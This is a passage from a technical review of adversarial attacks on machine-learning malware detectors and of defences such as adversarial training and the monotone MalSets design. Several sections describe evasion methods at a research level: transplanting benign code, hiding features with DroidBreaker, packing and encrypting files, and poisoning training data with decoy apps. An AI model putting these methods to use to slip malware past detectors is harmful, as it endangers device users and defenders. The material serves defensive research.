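Bostani and colleagues examined that question for Android, training more than 1,000 models over six months. One of their attacks, PK-Greedy, uses knowledge of the model and builds on Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation of benign code. Another, EvadeDroid, works without knowledge of the model's internals. They also trained models with PGD and JSMA, two attacks that change features without checking whether a working app could have them.

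On DREBIN features, the F1 on ordinary apps was as follows:

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Trained with PGD | Trained with JSMA | Trained with PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Linear SVM | 0.861 | 0.726 | 0.825 | 0.851 |
| Decision tree | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.821 |

Adversarial training did not worsen the neural networks' performance on unaltered apps, but the protection often didn't carry over to other attacks. A network trained with PK-Greedy gained 63.6% in robust accuracy against PK-Greedy and only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training with JSMA gave more even protection, with gains of 59.3% and 48.4% against the same two attacks, although JSMA's altered apps may be impossible to build.

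Small changes in training can also greatly affect robust accuracy. With another feature set, a decision tree's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the limit on changed features during training rose from 50 to 55. Training with realistic attacks is also slow. Producing one altered app takes more than 200 seconds, and even with a shortcut that reduces this to about one second, a single pass through the training data can take 15 hours.

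Normalization may do better where an attacker's transformations are known and reversible. In *Robust Learning Against Relational Adversaries*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022) extended their method to malware detection and report that it outperformed adversarial training by a wide margin. In the earlier work on code authorship, the normalized models took less than 12 hours to prepare and train, while adversarial training took more than 20 days.

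*Density Boosts Everything*, by Tian, Kong and colleagues, warns that defences with guarantees may also fail against aggressive attacks such as GAMMA. Whether a monotone model fails in this way depends on its features. The benign sections that GAMMA adds can lower byte shares but not the number of sections or imports.

On Windows, Kozak and colleagues found that adversarial training can deteriorate quickly as software changes. They started with boosted trees trained on EMBER data from before 2019. One version received extra training on 100,000 benign and 119,000 altered malicious programs, and another was retrained from scratch on the old and new data together. They set the thresholds using test files from before 2022 and kept them for later files. The table gives the share of altered malware detected:

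| Target false positive rate | Test files | Original | Extra training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | before 2022 | 91.2% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 2022–2024 | 69.6% | 77.9% | 51.8% |
| 0.1% | before 2022 | 52.4% | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| 0.1% | 2022–2024 | 47.4% | 46.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.01% | before 2022 | 31.9% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.01% | 2022–2024 | 26.2% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

The gains on older files are not all due to better resistance to attacks. Most of the altered files had been made to fool other models, and the original trees detected them about as often as unaltered malware. The retrained model also detected 95.7% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 90.9%.

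The retrained model may have collapsed on later files because it had learned to recognize traces of the attack tools rather than the malware. Kozak and colleagues found such traces when they trained a separate detector, EXE-scanner, to distinguish altered malware from benign programs. EXE-scanner relied on unusual numbers of sections, larger headers, changed byte histograms and file size. They concede that a benign program could trigger a false alarm because it is large.

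EXE-scanner checks files that the main detector has passed as benign. When the researchers ran the attacks directly against MalConv and EXE-scanner together, the pair detected 99% of GAMMA's files, while MalConv alone detected 59%. Against MAB-Malware, which mixes additions and edits, detection rose only from 10% to 18%.

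## Keeping the strongest evidence in a set of features

DREBIN's yes/no features suit a monotone classifier, because code that an attacker adds to an app can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. On recent, unaltered apps, however, the monotone trees and non-negative networks described so far did much worse than ordinary classifiers. In November 2026 Herzog and colleagues presented MalSets, a monotone detector that does about as well as most ordinary classifiers on unaltered apps. It differs from earlier designs mainly in how it combines an app's features.

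### Sums in the first layer

As explained at the start, the first layer of an ordinary network adds up one list of numbers per feature. For an app with the set of features S, it computes

r(S) = Σ w_s

where w_s is the list that the network has learned for feature s. To confirm that nothing else happens in this layer, Herzog and colleagues rebuilt a trained network as a program that looks up each feature's list and adds the lists together. It reproduced the network's results exactly.

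The network uses Grosse and colleagues' design, so r(S) consists of 200 numbers, called channels. High values raise the score in malicious channels and lower it in benign ones. An attacker can therefore add features to cancel evidence by lowering a malicious channel, or to outweigh it by raising a benign one. Both happened under a white-box attack. The average malicious channel was active in 28% of the apps before the attack and 13% afterwards, while the average benign channel went from 18% to 29%.

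Additive attacks also fool decision trees, which test features one at a time rather than summing them, so summing cannot fully explain why these attacks work.

A second weakness of most DREBIN-based detectors is that their list of features, usually 10,000 long, is fixed during training. DREBIN features are text strings, such as the name of a permission, a screen or a web address, and new ones appear all the time. In Herzog and colleagues' data, the list covered only 28% of a typical app's strings, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test apps had never occurred in the training year.

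### One bad part is enough

MalSets borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is. The method comes from drug research. *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) dealt with molecules that can take several shapes. A molecule works if any one of its shapes binds to the target, but the training data do not show which one.

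Spam with good words has a similar structure, since part of the message is still spam. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each email into parts and estimated the probability pⱼ that part j is spam. The whole message is legitimate only if every part is, so

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They tried four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half, and the best groups its words by whether they are typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral.

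The tests used 36,674 emails in order of date. The attacker added 500 good words to half of the spam messages, and the filters' thresholds were set so that 90% of alarms were correct:

| Filter | Spam detected, no added words | Spam detected, 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
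| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since half of the spam was unaltered, a detection rate of 50% means that naive Bayes missed almost every altered message. Splitting messages in half helped only a little, because 500 good words are enough to outweigh the signs of spam in both halves. Scattering the good words through the text reduced the splitting filter's detection rate further, to 50.6%.

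Sorting the words worked much better, but only against an attacker who had to guess which words the filter used. About nine in ten of the words that attacker added were not among the filter's 500 features. When the attacker added every good word on the filter's list to all the spam, the best filter detected 74% of it and logistic regression detected 6%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated at that point.

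Good words can lower a message's score under this formula, so even the best filter is not monotone. If the spam-like words give a probability of 0.6 and the remaining words 0.5, the message scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Added good words join the second group and can bring its probability down to almost 0, which lowers the score to about 0.6. Jorgensen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression filter on spam-like words alone. Good words had no effect on it, but it never detected more than 72% of the spam.

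### How MalSets scores an app

Herzog and colleagues make every feature a separate item, so that an added feature never shares an item with an old one. MalSets then works as follows:

1. **Extraction.** DREBIN's software lists the app's features as text strings.
2. **Text encoding.** A general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string into 3,072 numbers. The encoder does not change during training, and it accepts strings that nobody has seen before.
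3. **Feature network.** A small neural network, the same one for every feature, turns those numbers into 200 channels, none of them negative.
4. **Maximum.** For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any of the app's features produces.
5. **Score.** A weighted sum of the 200 maximums, with no negative weights, gives the score.

Write φⱼ(s) for the value of feature s in channel j. The score is then

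f(S) = b + Σ wⱼ rⱼ(S), where rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s) over all s in S and every wⱼ ≥ 0

If an attacker adds a set of features A, each channel becomes

rⱼ(S ∪ A) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(A)) ≥ rⱼ(S)

and therefore f(S ∪ A) − f(S) = Σ wⱼ (rⱼ(S ∪ A) − rⱼ(S)) ≥ 0.

This proof does not restrict the text encoder or the weights inside the feature network. Those weights can be negative because adding features does not change the channels of the existing ones. Only the 200 weights in the last step need a constraint, whereas a network that sums its features first needs one in every layer.

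Here is an invented example with two channels, in which the score is channel 1 plus channel 2 minus 2.5:

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suspicious network address | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Advertising library (added) | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Settings screen (added) | −0.8 | −0.7 |

With sums, the malware's channels are 2.5 and 2.0, so it scores 2.0. The two additions reduce the channels to 0.7 and 0.8, and the score drops to −1.0. With maximums, the channels stay at 2.0 and 1.8 after the additions, and the score stays at 1.3. MalSets would turn the negative values into zeros, which would not change the maximums.

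*Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) notes that sums are also monotone if no value is negative. But with a sum, a large harmless app can get a high score from many tiny contributions. If 3,000 of its features each contribute 0.001 to channel 1, the sum is 3.0, more than the malware's 2.5, while the maximum is 0.001. This could matter in practice, because apps in the benchmark have between 0 and 36,265 strings, with a median of 199.

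Maximums can also express rules that a single weighted sum cannot, such as "A and B, or C and D". Four channels can express this rule by responding to "A or C", "A or D", "B or C" and "B or D". An app with A and B activates all four, and so does one with C and D, but any other pair activates only three. The same method works for every monotone rule over yes/no features, because any such rule can be written as a list of groups of features, where an app must have at least one feature from every group. As with non-negative networks, the list may be far too long for 200 channels.

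### The benchmark

The test data came from Hypercube, a dataset designed to avoid common biases (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, *Beyond the TESSERACT*, 2025). The paper reports that the same five detectors scored consistently higher on one well-known dataset than on another from the same years. The first dataset counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, which may leave out the malware that is hardest to detect. Hypercube requires only two products to flag an app. It takes all its apps from Google Play, dates them by upload time, and has about nine benign apps for every malicious one.

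Herzog and colleagues used an extended version with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. As with the non-negative network, they trained each detector on apps from 2021 and added 400 newly labelled apps a month from January 2022. These were the new apps that the detector classified with the least confidence, with labels such as a team of analysts might provide. They tuned the settings on the first six months and reported results for the remaining 30.

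The attackers transplanted code from benign apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues had done, choosing from a stock of 33,280 pieces. They could add up to 100 pieces to an app:

- The first attacker picks pieces at random and knows nothing about the detector.
- The second also picks at random but leaves out pieces that would not change the detector's features.
- EvadeDroid tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the score.
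- AdvDroidZero searches in a more organized way, also using the detector's answers, and can add manifest entries.
- The white-box attacker knows the model and always adds the piece that lowers the score most.

Herzog and colleagues calculated the effect of each piece from stored lists of its features and did not build the altered apps. This favours the attacker, because some apps with 100 transplants would probably not work.

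They also adapted the white-box attack to MalSets. Because of the maximums, the effect of a piece A on the score is simply

Σ wⱼ max(0, rⱼ(A) − rⱼ(S))

which takes about a million operations to work out for all the pieces, instead of the trillion needed to process every feature again. No term in this sum can be negative, so the best an attacker can hope for is a piece that changes nothing.

### Results

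The evasion rates below are averages over the 30 months. All the detectors except the last two used the same 10,000 features.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion, random pieces | Evasion, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN's linear SVM | 0.305 | 67% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.269 | 69% | 100% |
| Linear, non-negative | 0.236 | 0% | 0% |
| LightGBM trees | 0.381 | 68% | 100% |
| LightGBM trees, monotone | 0.239 | 0% | 0% |
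| Grosse and colleagues' network | 0.375 | 50% | 100% |
| The same network, non-negative | 0.131 | 0% | 0% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 0.436 | 49% | 100% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 0.481 | 47% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who added code at random, knowing nothing about the detector, got about half or more of the detected malware past every ordinary detector in the table. Limiting its weights gave Sec-SVM no visible advantage over the ordinary SVM. Until the last layer was constrained, the maximums did not stop the white-box attack either, because the attacker could still raise the values of benign channels.

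None of the monotone detectors was ever evaded, as their design guarantees, so the useful comparison is F1. MalSets had a higher F1 than ten of the twelve earlier detectors in the study, including the ordinary network it was derived from, and scored 0.145 higher than the monotone trees. An unconstrained version of MalSets scored almost 0.10 higher than MalSets itself, so making the design robust lowered its F1 by a fifth.

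All these scores are low compared with the F1 of about 0.89 that Bostani and colleagues' networks reached with DREBIN features on other data. Chow and colleagues also measured averages of only 0.27 to 0.46 for five known detectors on Hypercube, so the low scores do not come from MalSets or competing detectors being badly built. Change over time seems to be a major cause, since MalSets had an F1 of 0.77 in the six months used for tuning, twice its average over the next 30 months.

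An F1 of 0.384 is far below what an antivirus vendor needs. If precision and detection rate were equal, MalSets would detect 38% of the malware and flag about 6.5% of the benign apps.

### Where the improvement comes from

Part of MalSets' lead over the older monotone detectors may come from differences in training. In the test period, 9.5% of the apps were malicious, so a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.17. The non-negative network scored 0.131, so lowering its threshold alone would have improved its score. MalSets' training gave malicious apps extra weight because there were few of them, but the non-negative network's training did not. When Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets with the non-negative network's settings, its F1 in the tuning months fell from 0.77 to 0.66.

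The study also measured how well each detector's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes, with lower scores being better. The monotone trees scored 6.1 and MalSets 6.7, so MalSets' advantage over the trees might shrink if both used the best possible thresholds.

The maximum itself contributed little once the last layer was constrained. With sums in place of maximums, F1 was 0.363 instead of 0.384. That version is a very simple model, because

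b + Σⱼ wⱼ Σₛ φⱼ(s) = b + Σₛ vₛ, where vₛ = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(s) ≥ 0

It is a weighted sum with no negative weights, like Fleshman and colleagues' logistic regression, except that a network computes each feature's weight from its text. It still scored far above the ordinary non-negative linear model's 0.236, so most of the improvement must come from the larger set of features, the text encoder or the training method.

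More elaborate last layers did not help. Herzog and colleagues tried three, including a min-max network, and their F1 ranged from 0.364 to 0.385.

### More features, fewer hidden overlaps

As with boosted trees, a monotone detector that flags a malicious app must also flag any benign app that has all of the malicious app's features. Such overlaps are rarer when the detector uses more features. For example, an unusual web address can distinguish a malicious app from an ordinary messaging app, but only if the detector checks web addresses.

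For each set of features, the table shows the share of malware affected and the F1 of monotone models that take maximums. One version learns separate numbers for each feature on its list, and the other uses the text encoder:

| Features | Malware contained in a benign app | F1, separate numbers per feature | F1, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.369 | 0.350 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 0.405 | 0.386 |
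| All strings | 3% | not possible | 0.384 (MalSets) |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 features raised F1 by about 0.036 in both versions. Using all strings removed most of the remaining overlaps but did not raise F1 further. The highest-scoring monotone model in the study, at 0.405, used a fixed list and no text encoder.

Using an open vocabulary did not reduce the constraint's relative effect on F1 either. With the text encoder and 10,000 features, the constraint lowered F1 by 18%, from 0.429 to 0.350. With all strings, it lowered F1 by 20%. The additional strings helped both the constrained and unconstrained models. They also made MalSets' confidence more trustworthy, which helps analysts choose which apps to examine, and the defender does not have to choose features.

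The 3% figure probably understates the overlaps in MalSets, because the final score depends on 200 channels and not on the strings themselves. A benign app can match or exceed a malicious one in every channel without containing its strings. Sarangi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the number of possible features is unlimited and sets may have two or more elements, because no monotone summary of fixed length can then always show whether one set contains another. For example, when each channel keeps the maximum value, an app needs at most 200 strings from any finite collection, the one with the highest value in each channel, to score at least as high as any app made from that collection.

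The text encoder's usefulness does not seem to depend on a deep understanding of the strings. OpenAI released the encoder in 2024, after part of the test period, so it could have already learned about some of the later apps. Herzog and colleagues therefore tried three older methods with the unconstrained model. With its best settings, each method did at least as well as the encoder, including one that learns nothing and only records which short sequences of letters a string contains.

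### When the detector learns from the attacks

A vendor who labels new apps every month will also label some that attackers have altered. In a further test, the white-box attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the monthly updates. The attacker stopped as soon as an app passed as benign in one version, and in the other kept altering it until the detector gave the wrong verdict with such high confidence that analysts would be unlikely to look at the app.

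| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacker stops early | F1, attacker also avoids analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM trees | 0.381 | 0.091 | 0.054 |
| Grosse and colleagues' network | 0.375 | 0.174 | 0.177 |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 0.323 | 0.341 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.303 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

Monthly updates reduced the evasion rate of the unconstrained version from 96.5% to 24.5%. It did almost as well as MalSets against the first attacker, even though every malicious app was attacked. If only some malware authors attack the detector, a vendor may be better off with the unconstrained version and regular retraining.

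That conclusion depends on the attacks staying similar. The attacker drew on the same collection of benign code throughout, and the detector may have learned to recognize that code. A new collection could make evasion easy again until analysts had labelled enough new examples. MalSets' result does not depend on which benign code the attacker uses, or on analysts finding the altered apps.

### Limits of the evidence and the guarantee

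The comparison uses only one dataset, from one app market. Herzog and colleagues chose it because they know of no equally careful collection for other markets, but malware in less closely supervised app stores may look different. The design should also work for other lists of strings, such as the functions that a Windows program imports. It does not work for byte histograms or header values, which added content can raise or lower.

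The guarantee also covers only added features. Removing or disguising a feature can lower the score if that feature supplied the highest value in some channel.

Monotonicity does not protect the training data either. Herzog and colleagues warn that attackers could poison MalSets by adding malicious features to benign apps. An attacker might publish harmless apps that contain every feature of a planned piece of malware. Once analysts had correctly labelled these apps benign, the monthly update would lower the scores of those features. An ordinary detector could learn to use the harmless apps' other features to tell them from the malware, but a monotone detector cannot, because it must score those apps at least as high as the malware.

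## Removing, hiding and rewriting the malicious evidence

If a monotone detector flags a file, it also flags any altered version in which no feature value has decreased. Attackers can still use malware that the detector already misses, or find a way to lower a feature value. Herzog and colleagues consider removal and obfuscation feasible but exclude both from their threat model. They also describe removing an app's malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Hiding a feature is easier than removing it, because the malware keeps what it needs while the extractor finds fewer features.

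### The effect of one hidden feature

In the invented MalSets example, the permission to send text messages gave a value of 2.0 in channel 1, and a suspicious network address gave 1.8 in channel 2. The score was 2.0 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 1.3. If the attacker encrypts the address so that the extractor can't find it, channel 2 falls to 0.2, the value the permission gives it. This lowers the score to −0.3, so the app passes even though it still contacts the address.

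If the app also had a second suspicious address, with a value of 1.5 in channel 2, the score would fall only to 1.0. Because each channel takes the maximum over the features, hiding the feature with the highest value lowers the channel only to the next-highest value, so a detector is safer when several features provide the same evidence.

In a weighted sum, hiding a feature lowers the score by that feature's full weight. An upper limit on the weights, as in Sec-SVM, therefore limits how much hiding any one feature can lower the score, though it does not protect against added features.

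### DroidBreaker

In the 2017 tests of Sec-SVM, simulated attackers could delete features from a list only if they came from an app's code. *DroidBreaker* hides features in actual apps, including some in the manifest. It can rename an app's components, encrypt its web addresses, and disguise its calls to system functions. It can also add components, addresses, calls and permissions. Permissions are the main type of feature it cannot hide.

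The attack first discards any change that would stop the app from building, then keeps the changes that most affect the detector's score. An attacker who knows the model chooses among these with a gradient method. An attacker who sees only the scores uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best sets of changes found so far.

To predict what a change does, the gradient method uses a table E with an entry for every feature j and every change i. The entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 otherwise. For a linear classifier, change i alters the score by

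Σⱼ wⱼ Eⱼᵢ

An ordinary classifier has negative weights, so an attacker can lower the score by either adding features or hiding them. With no negative weights, only hiding features can lower the score, and any feature introduced as a side effect raises it again. If disguising a call hides a feature with a weight of 0.8 but introduces one with a weight of 0.5, the score falls by only 0.3.

In tests on 100 malicious apps, the attacker who knew the model always succeeded. This attacker changed an average of 1.0 features against the ordinary SVM and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, compared with 20.7 and 26.6 for Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation. The attacker who saw only scores was limited to 40 queries per app. This attacker evaded four types of detector in 94% to 100% of cases on apps from 2018, and three of the four in 85% to 96% of cases on apps from 2020 to 2022.

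*DroidBreaker* also tests more strictly than earlier work whether the altered malware still works. It runs the original and altered apps on a real phone for four minutes each and checks that the altered app still makes the monitored system calls the original made. Of 50 apps, 46 passed. Two of the others broke even when rebuilt without changes, and the monitoring software failed on the remaining two. Transplantation was less practical than its reported success suggested. Because of a software incompatibility, the original code built only four of 100 apps against the ordinary SVM and none against Sec-SVM. After two repairs it built all of them, but only 32 of 50 passed the full test.

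Commercial scanners also did worse on the altered apps. On average, 27% of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal flagged an original app, but only 13% flagged its altered version. Signing the unchanged apps with a new certificate alone lowered the share to 22%, so about a third of the drop came from the new certificate rather than from hidden or added features.

None of the four detectors was monotone, and the success rates measure additions and hiding together. Additions would be useless against a monotone detector, so these rates probably overstate how well the attack would work against one. It would still succeed if the detector relied on a few features that can be disguised.

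### Equivalent code

Besides hiding features from the extractor, an attacker can exchange one feature for another. *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) measured the effect on a simple classifier based on the types of machine instruction a program contains. An automatic tool rewrote malicious programs with equivalent instructions, which made some types rarer and others more common. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 31%.

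Monotonicity doesn't help when the rarer instructions are suspicious. Counting equivalent instructions together, as Gimenez and colleagues propose for system calls, would help as long as each replacement adds at least as many instructions from the group as it removes. But the defender has to know in advance which instructions are equivalent.

Rewriting code doesn't fool every detector. The malware that Giri and colleagues rewrote hardly ever evaded either the ordinary or the smoothed trees, perhaps because EMBER features describe a file's header, imports, strings and byte frequencies, and much of that may survive when only the instructions change.

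### Packing and encryption

Packing hides most of these features at once, because a packed program's strings, code and most of its imports are no longer visible in the file. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points out that packing requires no optimization against a particular detector. An attacker can also pack a program several times with different tools, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020). The survey cites work by Aghakhani and colleagues that challenges the common belief that packing defeats all static analysis.

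Fleshman and colleagues packed about 80,000 benign and malicious files with a popular tool and scanned them again with two ordinary learned detectors and four antivirus products:

| Detector | Malware detected | Malware detected, packed | Benign files flagged | Benign files flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
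| Product 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Product 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Product 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

The learned detectors still caught most of the packed malware, but they also flagged a quarter to a third of the packed benign files. They had probably learned to associate packing with malware, because most of the packed files in their training data were malicious. Three of the products missed far more malware once it was packed. The fourth did slightly better, probably because it can unpack such files.

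This packing tool leaves recognizable traces. In *Evading Deep Learning-Based Malware Detectors via Obfuscation*, Etter, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) instead encrypted whole files and trained a program to choose the changes. They report a 27% to 49% improvement in evasion rate over widely used learned attacks that make smaller changes.

No one seems to have published a test of ordinary packing against a monotone or smoothed detector on its own. The closest is the attack that beat PEberus in the 2020 contest by hiding encoded malware inside new programs. Smoothing certificates don't protect against packing, because it changes almost the whole file, far more than any certificate covers.

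### Treating packing as suspicious

A defender can add a feature for whether a program is packed, as Incer and colleagues did. But if packing hides everything else about a malicious program, every packed benign program has all of the malware's remaining features, so a monotone detector that catches the malware must also flag every packed benign program. If 3% of benign programs are packed, the false positive rate is then at least 3%, however good the rest of the model is.

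Developers also pack legitimate programs to protect their code or shorten downloads, and the 2020 survey concludes that packing alone is not enough to show that a program is malicious. It suggests using obfuscation as one feature among several, which works when packing leaves some other evidence visible. An exception for packed programs that look harmless is safe only if it rests on evidence that attackers cannot fake, such as a trusted company's signature.

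### Content that the extractor fails to read

An extractor may also miss features because it cannot parse a file. PDFrate, for example, overlooked anything inside compressed objects. A monotone detector is particularly vulnerable to this, because a file with no features at all gets the lowest possible score:

f(0) ≤ f(x) for every x

The best possible outcome for the attacker is therefore an extractor that crashes and returns an empty list. Some apps in Herzog and colleagues' data did yield no strings, though nothing suggests that their developers intended this. The obvious remedy is to hold such files for another kind of analysis instead of passing them as benign. The classifier could also treat a failed extraction as a suspicious feature, but it would then flag every benign file that the extractor cannot read.

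### Malware that was never detected

The guarantee also does not help detect malware that scores below the threshold from the start, which is a large share of recent Android malware. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.8% of the malware from 2022 was misclassified before any attack. The figure fell to 46.9% when at least four antivirus products, rather than two, had to flag an app for it to count as malware, which leaves out some of the harder cases.

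Attackers can also start from a benign program. Fleshman and colleagues inserted a small piece of malicious code, built largely from instructions already present, into 13,560 benign Windows programs. The share flagged rose by only 0.4 percentage points for the n-gram model and 1.2 for MalConv. Three of the four antivirus products flagged hardly any more programs than before, and the fourth flagged an additional 22.1%.

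An n-gram model trained specifically to recognize these insertions was 97.6% accurate, so the evidence was present, but the detectors had not learned to use it. Monotonicity only ensures that the insertion doesn't lower the benign program's score. Raising that score enough to trigger an alarm requires suitable training data.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also target the training data, for example by publishing harmless decoy apps with features typical of malware. Herzog and colleagues leave measuring how much damage this would do to future work.

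MalSets' training offers some protection because it gives each malicious app about eight times the weight of a benign one. If the training data include 20 copies of a trojan, an attacker would need roughly 170 harmless decoys with the same features to outweigh them. But if the attacker publishes the decoys before releasing the trojan, there are no copies to outweigh, and far fewer decoys may be enough to lower the features' scores.

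The decoys also have to be among the 400 apps that analysts label each month, out of about 4,700 in the dataset. This may not be difficult, because the detector selects the apps it classifies with the least confidence, and these are likely to include harmless apps with suspicious features. The defender could give less weight to apps from new developers, but the detector would then learn more slowly about new kinds of legitimate software.

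### Replicant and the limits of retraining

*DroidBreaker* searches for changes separately for each app, while Replicant, the attack by McFadden and colleagues, learns a strategy it can reuse on new apps and detectors. At each step, Replicant either adds a piece of benign code or submits the app to the detector. During training, it earns a large reward for evasion and loses a point for each addition and each failed submission. It trains against a substitute detector, and the real detector returns only yes/no verdicts.

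The tests combined seven detectors, three feature sets and training data from two years, giving 42 possible substitutes and 42 possible targets, or 1,764 combinations. With at most 20 submissions per app, Replicant evaded detection in 78.8% of cases on average. The best earlier attack reached 65.2% and random additions reached 59.4%. Much of the success therefore comes from the added code rather than the strategy. These rates cover only malware that every detector caught before the attack.

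Replicant only adds code, so it cannot evade a monotone detector, and none of the seven detectors was monotone. But its learning method works with any set of changes, as long as the attacker can observe how they affect the features. An attacker could presumably give Replicant *DroidBreaker*'s ways of hiding features and train it against a monotone detector.

McFadden and colleagues also used Replicant to harden the detector. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full knowledge of the detector and added its altered apps to the detector's training data. Afterwards, such an attacker succeeded in 9.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% after 15 rounds based on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. Hardening with Replicant lowered the average F1 in the first month of testing from 0.80 to 0.75 but slightly raised the average over three years.

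The protection did not extend to unfamiliar code. The attacker succeeded in 8.7% of cases when attacker and defender used the same half of the benign code pieces, but in 91.3% when the attacker could use all of them. Retraining is one of the few options against hiding and packing, but these results suggest that it may fail when attackers switch to a new tool.

Adding new attacks to the monthly updates worked better, with an evasion rate of 0.6% and almost no loss of F1. However, the attackers in that test kept the strategies they had learned before the updates began, while a real attacker would adapt to the updates.

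### Does hiding evidence cost more than adding it?

Supporters of monotone models argue that forcing attackers to remove evidence makes evasion harder. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an import requires the source code, while ready-made tools can add sections automatically. They say their guarantee holds only if the defender updates the list of possible attacks as attackers' capabilities change.

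The objection is that attackers already routinely hide evidence. Etter and colleagues write that real attackers often encrypt or pack a whole file, and that even novices can use the necessary tools. *DroidBreaker* doesn't need source code. An attacker who already packs malware has no extra work to do when a vendor switches to a monotone detector.

Fleshman and colleagues searched 40,000 malicious files for the most important region of up to 2 KB in each and overwrote it. Only 0.13% of the files then evaded the n-gram model, and MalConv was hardly affected, even though the researchers didn't require the altered files to work. The evidence was spread throughout the files, so removing a small part was not enough. Packing, however, hides nearly the whole file in one step.

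The objection seems right about removal in general but wrong about the value of monotone models. Both learned detectors in the packing test still caught more than 90% of the packed malware. If an ordinary detector flags a packed file, the attacker can add harmless content until the file passes. A monotone detector prevents this, provided that the added content cannot lower any of the detector's features. The attacker then has to find another packer or change the malware itself.

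It is unclear how much this costs. Price data like the data Chen and colleagues gathered for Twitter accounts would help. Language models that write code might make rewriting malware cheaper, but *DroidBreaker*, Replicant and the attack by Etter and colleagues do not depend on them, so their results do not show how much cheaper.

### Watching what the program does

Disguising a function call in a file doesn't stop the program from making the call when it runs. In *DroidBreaker*'s test, the 46 apps that passed still made the same monitored calls as the originals. A monotone detector that used those calls as features would therefore have scored the altered apps at least as high as the originals. The hidden web addresses would also become visible when the apps used them.

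But malware can stay inactive in a test environment, which is partly why *DroidBreaker* used a real phone. Running programs is also slow. A month's worth of apps from Herzog and colleagues' dataset, at four minutes per app, would take one phone 13 days. Monitoring programs on users' own devices, as Kaspersky does, avoids both problems but may detect the malware only after it has done some damage.

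The antivirus products that Fleshman and colleagues tested seem to have relied little on behaviour when scanning files. After small modifications that left the malware's behaviour unchanged, 13% to 78% of the files evaded detection. The researchers had switched off any cloud features that could upload files, so the products may do better in normal use.

### Pairing a monotone model with an ordinary one

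Incer and colleagues' hybrid also makes hiding harder, because it flags a file if either its monotone classifier or its ordinary one does. The attacker has to hide suspicious features to evade the monotone classifier, but the ordinary classifier may treat signs of hiding as suspicious, as both learned detectors did with packing. Adding harmless content to compensate can raise the monotone score again, so the attacker has to find changes that evade both classifiers.

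The hybrid helps less if packing hides enough to fool both classifiers, and it also inherits the ordinary classifier's false alarms on packed benign files. If only the ordinary classifier flags a packed file, a vendor could send the file to a sandbox instead of blocking it immediately. This would block fewer legitimate programs by mistake, but malware that stays inactive in the sandbox would get through.
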